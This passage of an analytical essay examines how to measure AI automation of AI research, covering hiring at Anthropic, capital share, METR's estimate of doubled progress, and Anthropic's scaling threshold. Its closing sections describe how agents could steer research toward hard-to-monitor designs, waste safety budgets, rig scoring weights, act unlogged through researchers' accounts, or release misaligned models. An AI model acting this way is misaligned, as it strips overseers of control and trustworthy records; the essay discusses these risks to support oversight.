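Headcount also can't show how many people a company would have hired without AI. Suppose a manager hires eight researchers this year instead of ten because agents can do the work of the other two. Headcount rises by eight, and the staff list doesn't record the two hires the manager decided not to make.

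### How automation can make researchers more valuable

Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before AI fully replaces it. They cite *O-Ring Automation* (2026), by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. In an O-ring model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product. When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better.

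Suppose a sparse-attention project has five tasks, and a researcher who divides the week among them does each one to 80% of the best possible standard. The project then achieves 0.8^5, or 33%, of its potential value. If AI takes over three of the tasks and does each to 90%, the researcher has two and a half times as long for each of the other two and does them to 95%. The project then achieves 0.9^3 × 0.95^2, or 66%, of its potential value.

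In both cases the project is worth nothing without the researcher, because nobody else can do the remaining tasks. Automating three fifths of the job has doubled the researcher's value to the company.

Now suppose AI also learns to do the last two tasks to a 90% standard. The project then achieves 59% with no researcher and 66% with one.

| Stage | Project's value with the researcher | Without the researcher | What the researcher adds |
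|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do none of the tasks | 33% | 0% | 33 points |
| AI can do three | 66% | 0% | 66 points |
| AI can do all five | 66% | 59% | 7 points |

The researcher's value doubles and then falls by about 90%. A company with plenty of ideas to test would have good reason to hire more people at the middle stage and might stop hiring at the last one. Headcount can therefore grow while much of the work is being automated, and by the time it falls, AI may already be able to do the whole job. A company that wanted only a fixed amount of research could cut staff sooner, but companies racing to build better models are unlikely to limit their research that way.

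The example also shows why rating tasks one at a time can mislead. AI's 90% is better than the 80% a researcher reaches when doing all five tasks, but worse than the 95% the researcher reaches when doing only two. The researcher is worth keeping on those two tasks only because AI does the other three.

### Fewer juniors at Anthropic

A company can change the kind of people it hires before it changes how many it hires. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They used employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and interviewers' scorecards, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a detailed Chinese account of the study. They also interviewed 17 employees at length.

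Since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of all its technical staff. Advertisements for junior jobs dropped especially sharply after December 2025.

The number of juniors probably still grew, because these figures are shares and Anthropic tripled in size in a year. Technical staff also fell from 61% to 56% of all employees, according to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026). At these percentages, a company that grew from 1,000 people to 3,000 would go from 128 junior technical staff to 235. Anthropic attributes the fall to 56% to the normal growth of business departments and to coding tools that let non-technical staff build their own software, so it doesn't show that AI was replacing engineers.

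Managers provide the most direct evidence that AI changed hiring. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. They may still have been expanding their teams, for example by hiring eight people instead of ten. Their answers also depend on guessing how many people they would have hired without AI, and similar guesses make other staff surveys unreliable.

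Differences between roles support the same conclusion. Junior staff numbers grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work, which a company-wide preference for experience would not explain. The effect was especially strong for performance engineers, who make software run faster. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an interviewee from the study, who said that Claude's help with their work "basically overnight changed what we were looking for".

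Wilmers and colleagues also tested whether agents let existing engineers produce more, which would reduce managers' need to hire. They followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and compared them with 74 who had not yet done so, controlling for lasting differences between engineers and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Engineers produced significantly more code after adopting agents. People deleted or reversed agents' code within 90 days about as often as code the same engineer wrote by hand in the same month and part of the codebase.

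However, the engineers didn't adopt agents at random times. The study acknowledges this limitation, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. An engineer may start using an agent just as a project begins to need a lot of code, in which case output would have risen without the agent.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the agents that supposedly reduce the need for junior staff. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays criticism of the report's motives and framing from researchers who spoke to the Guardian shortly before the company's expected stock-market listing. The junior share may also be falling because Anthropic's growing fame and wealth let it recruit experienced people who would once have gone elsewhere.

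Junior hiring has weakened at other kinds of company too. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports few layoffs but reduced hiring, based on interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses American payroll records up to September 2025. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The comparison accounts for changes that affect a whole firm, and the result holds when technology companies are excluded.

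This makes it less likely that Anthropic's shift is only a side effect of its own success. But neither study covers AI research specifically, and Anthropic's figures cover its technical departments as a whole. We could only tell whether agents are replacing AI researchers if companies published the numbers by team and level, with a shared definition of "junior".

### Hiring for judgment

Changes in what a company looks for in applicants reveal more about decisions than the number of people it hires. Wilmers and colleagues analysed interviewers' scorecards for thousands of Anthropic employees hired since 2024. For technical jobs, interviewers increasingly wrote about autonomy and judgment, and gave relatively less weight to expertise in a particular field. The share of assessments that mentioned skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15%.

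The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* covers an interview in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explains the preference for experienced staff by saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". An experienced researcher once needed a large team to test ideas, but Claude can now do much of that team's work.

This fits the O-ring argument, with judgment as the task that AI has not yet taken over. It is also indirect evidence that people at Anthropic still make important choices, since the company would have little reason to pay for judgment it didn't use. But scorecards don't show which choices those are. A new hire might decide which model variants to keep, or might mostly decide the order in which to answer agents' questions.

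Hiring few juniors could also leave AI research with fewer people later who can tell whether an agent's experiment was any good. Hochstein points out that senior engineers start out as junior ones, so an industry that stops hiring beginners will eventually run out of experts.

### Why sessions wait for people

By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that people there worked, and 19 hours in the research organisation. Yet Wilmers and colleagues found that interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for human input, and concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck.

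The waiting share can be high simply because people open more sessions than they can attend to. Suppose an agent works for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of a researcher's attention. Five agents are enough to keep the researcher busy all day, and each spends 20% of its time waiting. If the researcher opens 20 sessions, they can still answer only one agent every three minutes, so each agent works for 12 minutes of every hour and waits for 48. The waiting share rises from 20% to 80%, while the total amount of work stays the same.

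In this example, a second researcher would double the output, but faster agents would not increase it. A company with busy researchers and idle agents therefore has a reason to keep hiring. The company could also let agents continue without asking, which costs less than paying another salary. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to be increasingly tempted to do this, because the steps that people still control cause a growing share of the delay.

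It is unclear how much the waiting costs. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent waiting for an answer needs hardly any computing power, and employees may have finished with some sessions and forgotten to close them.

The amount that agents write is better evidence of a shortage of attention. Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long it would take to read agents' output at 250 words a minute. An employee in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read what their agents produce in a week, more than the 168 hours in a week. An employee in marketing and communications would need 12 hours.

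Nobody reads all of the agents' output, so employees write instructions for groups of agents, have one agent review another's work, and use an agent to sort requests from the others. This "meta-work" rose from about 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Meetings also grew by 16% per person among technical staff in a year. Wilmers and colleagues suggest this is because engineers now do more strategic work, which they have to discuss with one another.

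### Capital share

If a company does replace people with agents, part of its spending moves from salaries to computing power. Chan and colleagues propose tracking this with the capital share:

capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

Companies already record both amounts for budgeting and tax, so this is one of the easiest of GovAI's metrics to calculate, but it is much harder to interpret.

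A company that spends $1 billion a year on research staff and $4 billion on compute, with no other research costs, has a capital share of 80%. If it trains a much larger model the next year, raising its compute costs to $9 billion, its capital share rises to 90%, even though the same people are doing the same work in the same way.

Automation can also increase while the capital share falls. If AI makes researchers more valuable, as in the O-ring example, competitors will offer them more money. Doubling the original company's salaries to $2 billion would lower its capital share from 80% to 67%. Halving the price of compute would have the same effect.

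The metric also has little room to rise at companies that already spend heavily on training. If the company with $9 billion of compute replaced half its staff with agents that cost $100 million a year to run, its capital share would rise from 90% to 95%, only half the increase caused by the larger training run.

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. These totals cover whole companies, including the chips that serve customers, so they can't be used in the formula without adjustment.

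The capital share could easily rise without automation. If research compute grew fourfold in a year and payroll threefold, in line with Anthropic's growth in staff, a capital share of 80% would rise to 84%.

Automation may still have indirectly caused some of the growth in compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that labour and compute limit each other's usefulness, because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, and compute is useless without ideas to test. When agents help a team produce more ideas and code, the company has more reason to buy chips for experiments. A rising capital share could therefore reflect agents replacing staff, agents creating demand for experiments, or an unrelated decision to train a bigger model.

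### What the compute is for

Breaking compute down by purpose helps to separate these cases. Chan and colleagues suggest categories for evaluation, experiments, internal agents, customer use and the stages of training. The table applies a simpler version to the company with $1 billion of staff costs. It compares a year in which the company spends an extra $5 billion on a larger training run with a year in which it spends the same amount on agents.

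| Annual spending | At first | After a larger training run | After a large increase in agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Training | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Experiments | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Internal agents | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Capital share | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Agents' share of research compute | 5% | 2% | 58% |

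The capital share is 90% in both later cases, but agents' share of research compute falls in one and rises more than tenfold in the other.

Customers' compute use is a useful comparison for internal agents' compute use, although it is not research spending. If both double, the company may simply have grown, but if only internal use doubles, AI is more likely to be taking on more of the company's own work. Even then, customer use could be flat because a competitor has released a better product. More efficient models could also hide an increase in agents' work, because each task would need less compute.

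Agents also use compute in two ways. An agent that designs and launches 50 training experiments needs some compute to reason and write code, and perhaps far more to run the experiments. Only the first part would count as compute for internal agents. The rest would count as compute for experiments, as it would if a person had launched them.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log each job's type, user, model and hours of chip time, mainly to check whether they have slowed down research on more capable models. If the log also recorded whether a person or an agent launched each job, it would show how much experimental compute agents were directing. It wouldn't show who chose the research question or decided which of the resulting variants to keep.

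Anthropic, which has published its own compute allocation, expects the numbers to shift if AI developers coordinate to slow down.

Such a breakdown can show how much compute goes to safety research, but that share must be interpreted as carefully as the capital share. If safety teams use $400 million of the example company's original $4 billion of compute, they have 10%. After the larger training run they have 4.4%, although they can run as many experiments as before. Companies should therefore publish the amount as well as the percentage. They should also explain what they count as safety, because a test for dangerous behaviour, for example, may also help the company make its next model more capable.

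Outsiders have had trouble checking this figure. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR's assessment of Anthropic was meant to include verifying the compute allocated to safety, but that this check was removed from the scope partway through.

### The people who make the chips

Even a company with no research staff would depend on human labour. Its compute spending pays for chips and electricity, and so indirectly for the people who design the chips, run the factories and maintain the power stations. The ordinary capital share counts all of this spending as capital.

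Chan and colleagues mention a broader measure from the economist Philip Trammell, the network-adjusted capital share. It would measure how far a process such as AI R&D could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain.

Tracing an AI company's spending through its suppliers, and their suppliers in turn, gives an adjusted capital share, which is the fraction of research spending that never pays for human work. Suppose the company's capital share is 80%, and half of every dollar it spends on compute eventually becomes somebody's wages. The adjusted share is then 40%. If chip factories replaced many of their workers with robots, the adjusted share would rise even if nothing changed at the AI company itself.

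Profits make the adjusted figure harder to interpret. If a chipmaker with few competitors raises its prices and keeps the extra money as profit, a smaller fraction of each dollar spent on its chips goes to wages, even though the same people are making the same chips.

The adjusted share also measures something different from most metrics of AI R&D automation. It could be low even at a company where agents chose every experiment and approved every model, if thousands of people were building the company's data centres.

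## Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research

Acceleration is how much faster AI systems improve because AI helps to make them. It concerns the output of research, unlike staff and computing power, which a company puts in. An analyst can estimate acceleration from AI's share of the work, by calculating how much faster the research as a whole should go. Another method is to measure how fast models are improving and then estimate how much of any change in that rate AI caused.

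### From a share of the work to a speed

The calculation starts from Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run on many of them at once, so the rest of the program soon takes up most of the running time.

Suppose a research project needs 100 hours of work, and AI takes over 90 of them and works ten times as fast as people. AI's part then takes 9 hours and people's part still takes 10, so the project takes 19 hours and is about 5.3 times as fast. The table applies Amdahl's law, 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), to a range of values for the share of work AI takes over (*p*) and its speed relative to people (*s*).

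| Share of original working time AI takes over (*p*) | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

The same share of work done by AI can speed up research by very different amounts, depending on how fast the AI is. If AI is only twice as fast as people, giving it almost all the work nearly doubles the pace. If it is instant, raising its share from 90% to 99% makes the project another ten times faster, because the work left to people falls from 10% to 1%.

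The first row uses 26% because that is the share of Anthropic's research that the company rated as AI-led in August 2026. Anthropic's research could still have sped up by more than 35%, because the 26% is a share of rated work, while *p* is a share of the hours people used to spend. AI also speeds up work it doesn't lead. Suppose the ratings did correspond to hours, and AI made the AI-led work ten times as fast and the 64% of work rated one level lower twice as fast. Research overall would then be 2.2 times as fast, and more than half of the time saved would come from work that AI doesn't lead.

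Amdahl's law also covers only the time saved on the original project. Researchers use some of that time for tasks they would never have started without AI, but the formula doesn't include these tasks or the quality of the work. An agent that catches a bug before a month-long training run may save few working hours but prevent a flawed result. If an agent runs experiments carelessly, someone has to redo them.

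The third omission is computing power. Suppose a sparse-attention project takes ten weeks, five of them spent on work and five spent waiting for training runs to start and finish. If AI makes the work 5.3 times as fast, the work takes just under one week, but the waiting still takes five. The whole project then takes nearly six weeks, so it is only 1.7 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

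Because the calculation leaves out so much, measuring the models themselves is more promising. METR tried this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its assessment on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

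METR called this access unprecedented. It included metrics on the main stages of training, scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of speed-up, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). However, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

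*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

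### Where the factor of two comes from

The published part of the case relies on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index to combine results from many benchmarks into one score, which is useful because models eventually saturate any single test.

METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. Models that Anthropic never released have no launch date, but METR could date them by the day most employees got access.

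| METR's estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment, including unpublished evidence | About 2 |

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a figure of about 29 index points a year for the recent trend. The earlier trend must then have been about 15 points a year, so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the old pace in a single year.

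As Brinsa points out, the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range in the second row comes from changing the assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. This assumption matters because a point on the index has no natural size, so nobody can say directly whether a rise from 140 to 150 is as large an improvement as a rise from 100 to 110. If an analyst spaces the hard tasks further apart, recent gains look bigger, and so does the acceleration. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the data can't rule out a figure close to 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration.

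METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the combined trend a less accurate measure of real ability.

### A jump or a faster climb

One good model can look like an acceleration. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, a new kind of model adds eight points at once, and the old trend then continues. Progress in the year of the jump is 23 points, about 1.5 times the usual amount, but the next year it is 15 again.

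A similar jump happened with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's August risk report placed its Opus models on the old trend line and its Mythos models several months ahead of it, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company believed AI had not caused the jump.

Mowshowitz thinks that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. But the newer, unreleased models kept improving too fast for that, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A jump may still explain part of the rise, because when dprkay redrew METR's graph, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data well.

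The difference matters for forecasts. A jump raises the level of ability once, while a steeper slope adds more every month.

### How much of the change AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It reached this figure by judgment, after considering what else could have changed.

METR is most confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute had been growing all along, so it could explain an acceleration only by growing faster than before. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

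AI may speed up research by making more experiments practical. One researcher told METR that researchers had been skipping some experiments because writing the code for a single idea could take two days. With AI writing the code, they tried far more ideas. Another researcher, however, thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it was due to AI.

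METR also looked at informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. In October, the average vote was that Anthropic's strongest internal model made them twelve times as fast at their own work. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence, and converting their results into a pace of AI progress is even less reliable. Redwood Research guessed that progress would double if researchers worked five times as fast. It also considered that Anthropic might have expected a doubling only when its survey figure reached 40. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a twelvefold speed-up would multiply the pace by 2.9 under Redwood's guess and by 1.6 under the other assumption. The polls are consistent with METR's factor of two, but also with a wide range of other estimates.

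If progress went from one unit a year to two, and AI caused 80% of the extra unit, Anthropic would now be making 1.2 units a year without AI. AI is therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, rather than twice as fast. If progress had instead risen to 1.3 or 3 units a year, the lower and higher paces that would not have surprised METR, the same calculation would give speedups from AI of about 1.2 and 2.1 times.

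### The case for other causes

Hiring could explain some of the acceleration, since Anthropic tripled in size in a year. If *n* people produce *n*^0.6 times as much as one, as in the earlier example, three times the staff would produce almost twice the research. But that would explain an acceleration only if the company had previously grown more slowly or gained less from each new hire. METR had the headcount data and still attributed most of the change to AI, but outsiders can't see exactly how it separated the effects of AI and hiring.

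The choice of baseline could also exaggerate the acceleration, even if every measurement is accurate. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If its normal pace was 20 index points a year instead of 15, the current pace of 29 would be about 1.5 times as fast as normal.

AI progress has also sped up before for reasons unrelated to automation. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Once researchers had discovered this better way to train and use models, every new model could benefit from it. A similar discovery could explain a faster pace at Anthropic, although AI may have helped make that discovery.

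A company could test these explanations by publishing quarterly changes in its rate of progress, along with its headcount, compute and use of agents. If progress sped up in teams that adopted agents early but not in similar teams that adopted them late, hiring and general discoveries would become less plausible causes. Anthropic has not published most of the relevant numbers.

### What Anthropic removed

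Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, while METR could disclose that it had done so. METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the main omissions:

- key intermediate measures of progress
- estimates of algorithmic progress, which is how much better training methods are getting
- details of bottlenecks
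- forecasts for future models

A reader would most want to see the material on algorithmic progress, which could show whether research itself had sped up, and on bottlenecks, which could show whether the faster pace was likely to last.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the company's scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

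The concern about competitors is reasonable, particularly for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, because a method that lets one company double its pace could do the same for another. But the redactions leave the published evidence weaker than the evidence behind METR's conclusion. A reader who doubts the factor of two can examine little besides the AECI graph, where estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9.

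Even the unredacted evidence might not settle the question. According to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain what to conclude from it.

Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided compute between safety research and work on more capable models. METR therefore can't say whether AI was speeding up both kinds of research equally, which matters because faster progress is more dangerous if safety work falls behind.

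### Compute as the limit

If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI research, a shortage of computing power could still keep the pace from rising much further. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may wait days for chips, and if every chip is already in use, more ideas for experiments only make the queue longer.

A standard economic formula shows how much depends on whether labour can replace compute:

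research output = (½*L*^*r* + ½*K*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/σ

*L* is research labour, including the work of agents, and *K* is compute for experiments. Both start at 1. As in Kwa's analysis of code, σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is low when each input is of little use without the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *K*. In the table, compute stays fixed while AI increases labour.

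| σ | Labour 5 times as large | Labour 50 times as large | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 7.1 | No limit |
| 2 | 2.6 | 16 | No limit |

The first row is another case of Amdahl's law, with compute as the limit instead of the work that only people can do. Even unlimited labour can at most double output. In the other rows, output keeps growing as labour increases.

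The three rows are still fairly close together after a fivefold rise in labour. A measured doubling is compatible with all of them, so it can't show whether the next tenfold rise in labour will produce much more research or hardly any more.

One reply is that agents can also make better use of the chips. On the TasteVal benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert to reach the same result. If agents doubled what researchers learned from each hour of chip time, the 1.7 in the table would rise to 2.9. Skill at choosing experiments therefore matters more when compute is scarce. But the TasteVal tasks were small, and the faults of some methods appear only in large training runs, which require a lot of compute however well a researcher chooses them.

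The example of the researcher who used to skip experiments is another reason to doubt that compute is already the tightest limit. If coding time stopped people from trying an idea, chips must have been available to run it. But as agents remove that obstacle, demand for chips rises, and a company that once had spare capacity may run out.

Tadepalli's argument that research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration and METR's finding about training compute could both be right, because training compute can keep growing at its old rate while a company gives its researchers far more chips for experiments. The extra chips would matter most if agents were supplying enough ideas and code to use them, in which case it makes little sense to credit the acceleration to the chips or the agents alone.

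*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence that acceleration won't soon reach a limit, because METR saw the internal data and interviewed people who would have noticed a bottleneck. The analysis behind the finding is among the redacted parts.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

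Anthropic's safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), include a threshold for automated R&D that the company can reach in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress could undergo a "dramatic acceleration" that probably has to do with automation.

In August, Anthropic did not think its models met the first condition. One piece of evidence was CoBench, an internal test in which a model has to find the root cause of problems the company has already solved. The test excludes problems that Mythos Preview handled reliably. According to Mowshowitz, the reported score was 62.8%, while Anthropic would associate a score of 85% with a model able to replace its research staff.

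The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models when AI was not doing so. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend would lead to further acceleration.

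An earlier version of the policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026 because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier than doubling the rate of progress.

In the policy's example, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together have the same effect as nine times as much compute. At double the rate, two such years fit into one, so the combined gain is 9 × 9, or 81. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in that year. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress, so AI that speeds up only algorithmic progress has to triple its pace to double the overall rate.

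Anthropic regards the threshold as an early warning. It is most concerned about a feedback loop in which each generation of models speeds up work on the next, with a combined gain of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a single year. Based on the policy's example, that would be roughly three to ten times the normal rate of progress.

### Just below two

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident about this than before. Anthropic's clearest tests had also stopped showing improvements, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

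Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. These judgments are compatible, since a warning is supposed to come before the danger. Anthropic's models may therefore have already crossed the threshold when the company told the public in August that they had not.

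Ajeya Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding from METR's findings and the wording of the policy that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

METR's central figures don't quite establish this. If Anthropic's pace without AI would now be 1.2 times the old rate, doubling it would require 2.4 times the old rate, but METR's estimate is about 2. That is enough only when compared with the old rate. The policy seems to require both comparisons, although its wording leaves some doubt about whether the expected rate should also exclude AI's contribution.

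This calculation is less important because the threshold uses the word "expect", so Anthropic doesn't have to wait until it has measured a doubling. In a securities filing in early November, quoted by Cotra, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

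An expectation is a sensible basis for an early warning, since a company that waits for several generations of data may respond only after the acceleration is well under way. Expectations are also harder than data for outsiders to check. METR saw forecasts for a future Anthropic model, but Anthropic redacted them from the published assessment.

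## Records of who decides which models are kept and deployed

Faster research produces more model variants, and a company has to drop most of them. Estimates of acceleration don't show whether people or AI systems choose which ones to keep. Anthropic, for example, could double its research pace with a committee that approves every checkpoint, or with AI agents that choose checkpoints without telling anyone. Outsiders would need records of individual selection decisions to tell these cases apart, and AI companies rarely publish them.

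### Seven decisions in the life of a model

A project such as sparse attention can go through seven selection decisions between the first idea and the day the company retires the resulting model. The table describes a record that would show who made each one.

| Decision | What the record would contain |
|---|---|
| 1. Which idea to try | Who proposed the idea, what it competed with, and who gave it staff and chips |
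| 2. Which experiment to scale up | The request for more compute, who approved it, and which requests they turned down |
| 3. Which checkpoint to continue | The checkpoint each training run started from, who or what selected it, and the alternatives |
| 4. Which change enters the main model | Who approved the change to the core training recipe, and the test results they saw |
| 5. Which model to deploy internally | Who gave staff and agents access to the model, and on what conditions |
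| 6. Which model to release | Who approved the release, the risk assessment they used, and who could have blocked it |
| 7. Which model to retire | Who ordered the retirement, and why |

A company may choose between checkpoints hundreds of times for every model it releases. Complete records are therefore much easier to keep for the last few of these choices than for the early ones.

Customers never see the fifth decision, whether to deploy a model internally, but it affects all the later ones. A model in internal use can help develop and test its successors, so whoever approves that use also gives the model a part in the next round of decisions.

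Companies probably have parts of these records already. Training software can record which checkpoint a run started from and which account launched it. But if an agent works through a researcher's account, the log will list the researcher. And if the log includes only the checkpoint that was chosen, nobody can tell from it what the alternatives were.

### Variants nobody looks at

A script can remove a variant based on an automatic score before any person or agent has judged it. For example, it may stop training runs that are going badly, or delete every checkpoint except the one with the highest test score.

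Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, so nobody has to judge the slower versions.

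Suppose a team trains 12 variants of sparse attention and keeps one. A script removes six with low scores, an agent that reads the results removes three more, and a researcher picks one of the last three. The project's records may list the researcher as having chosen the variant, although the researcher rejected only two of the 11 dropped variants. A fuller record would list every variant and who or what rejected it.

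Counting rejections would exaggerate the script's influence if all six variants it discarded were hopeless. To check, the company could sometimes add a discarded variant to the finalists without telling the researcher which one it was. If researchers often picked the discarded variant, the script would be discarding variants that people would have chosen.

The record also has to show who wrote the scoring rule. For example, variant A might score 90 on long documents and 70 on tests for cheating, where higher means less cheating, while variant B scores 80 and 85. A wins by 84 to 81.5 if long documents count for 70% of the total, but B wins by 82.5 to 80 if the two tests count equally. An agent that can change how much each test counts can therefore decide which variant is kept, even if a person always picks the one with the highest total.

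### Direction-setting and authorization

Pistillo and colleagues, in Apollo Research's report on what they call "handoff", divide decision-making into direction-setting and authorization. Direction-setting means choosing research questions and experiments. Authorization means approving steps that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if wrong, such as an expensive training run, a deployment, or weaker monitoring of agents.

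A company can give AI agents control over the choice of projects or the launch of training runs without giving them both. For example, agents might propose every project while an executive approves every large training run, or people might choose all the projects and let agents launch the runs.

The dangers differ too. An agent that sets directions could steer a company towards model designs that are hard to monitor, or use up the safety budget on pointless experiments. Each step might look reasonable to the person who approves it. An agent that can authorize deployments could release a model despite tests showing it was misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its developers didn't intend.

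Choosing a checkpoint may be too small a decision to need formal approval and too technical to seem like research strategy, but every later variant descends from the chosen checkpoint. A company that reported only on its research agenda and formal approvals would leave this choice out. Pistillo and colleagues include it in a footnote that lists decisions governments might want to track.

### What companies say about who decides

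OpenAI has made the clearest public statement, saying that people choose the research directions, assess the results, and decide on scaling up, pausing and deployment. Fortune (2026) described the company as "careful to stress that humans remain in charge".

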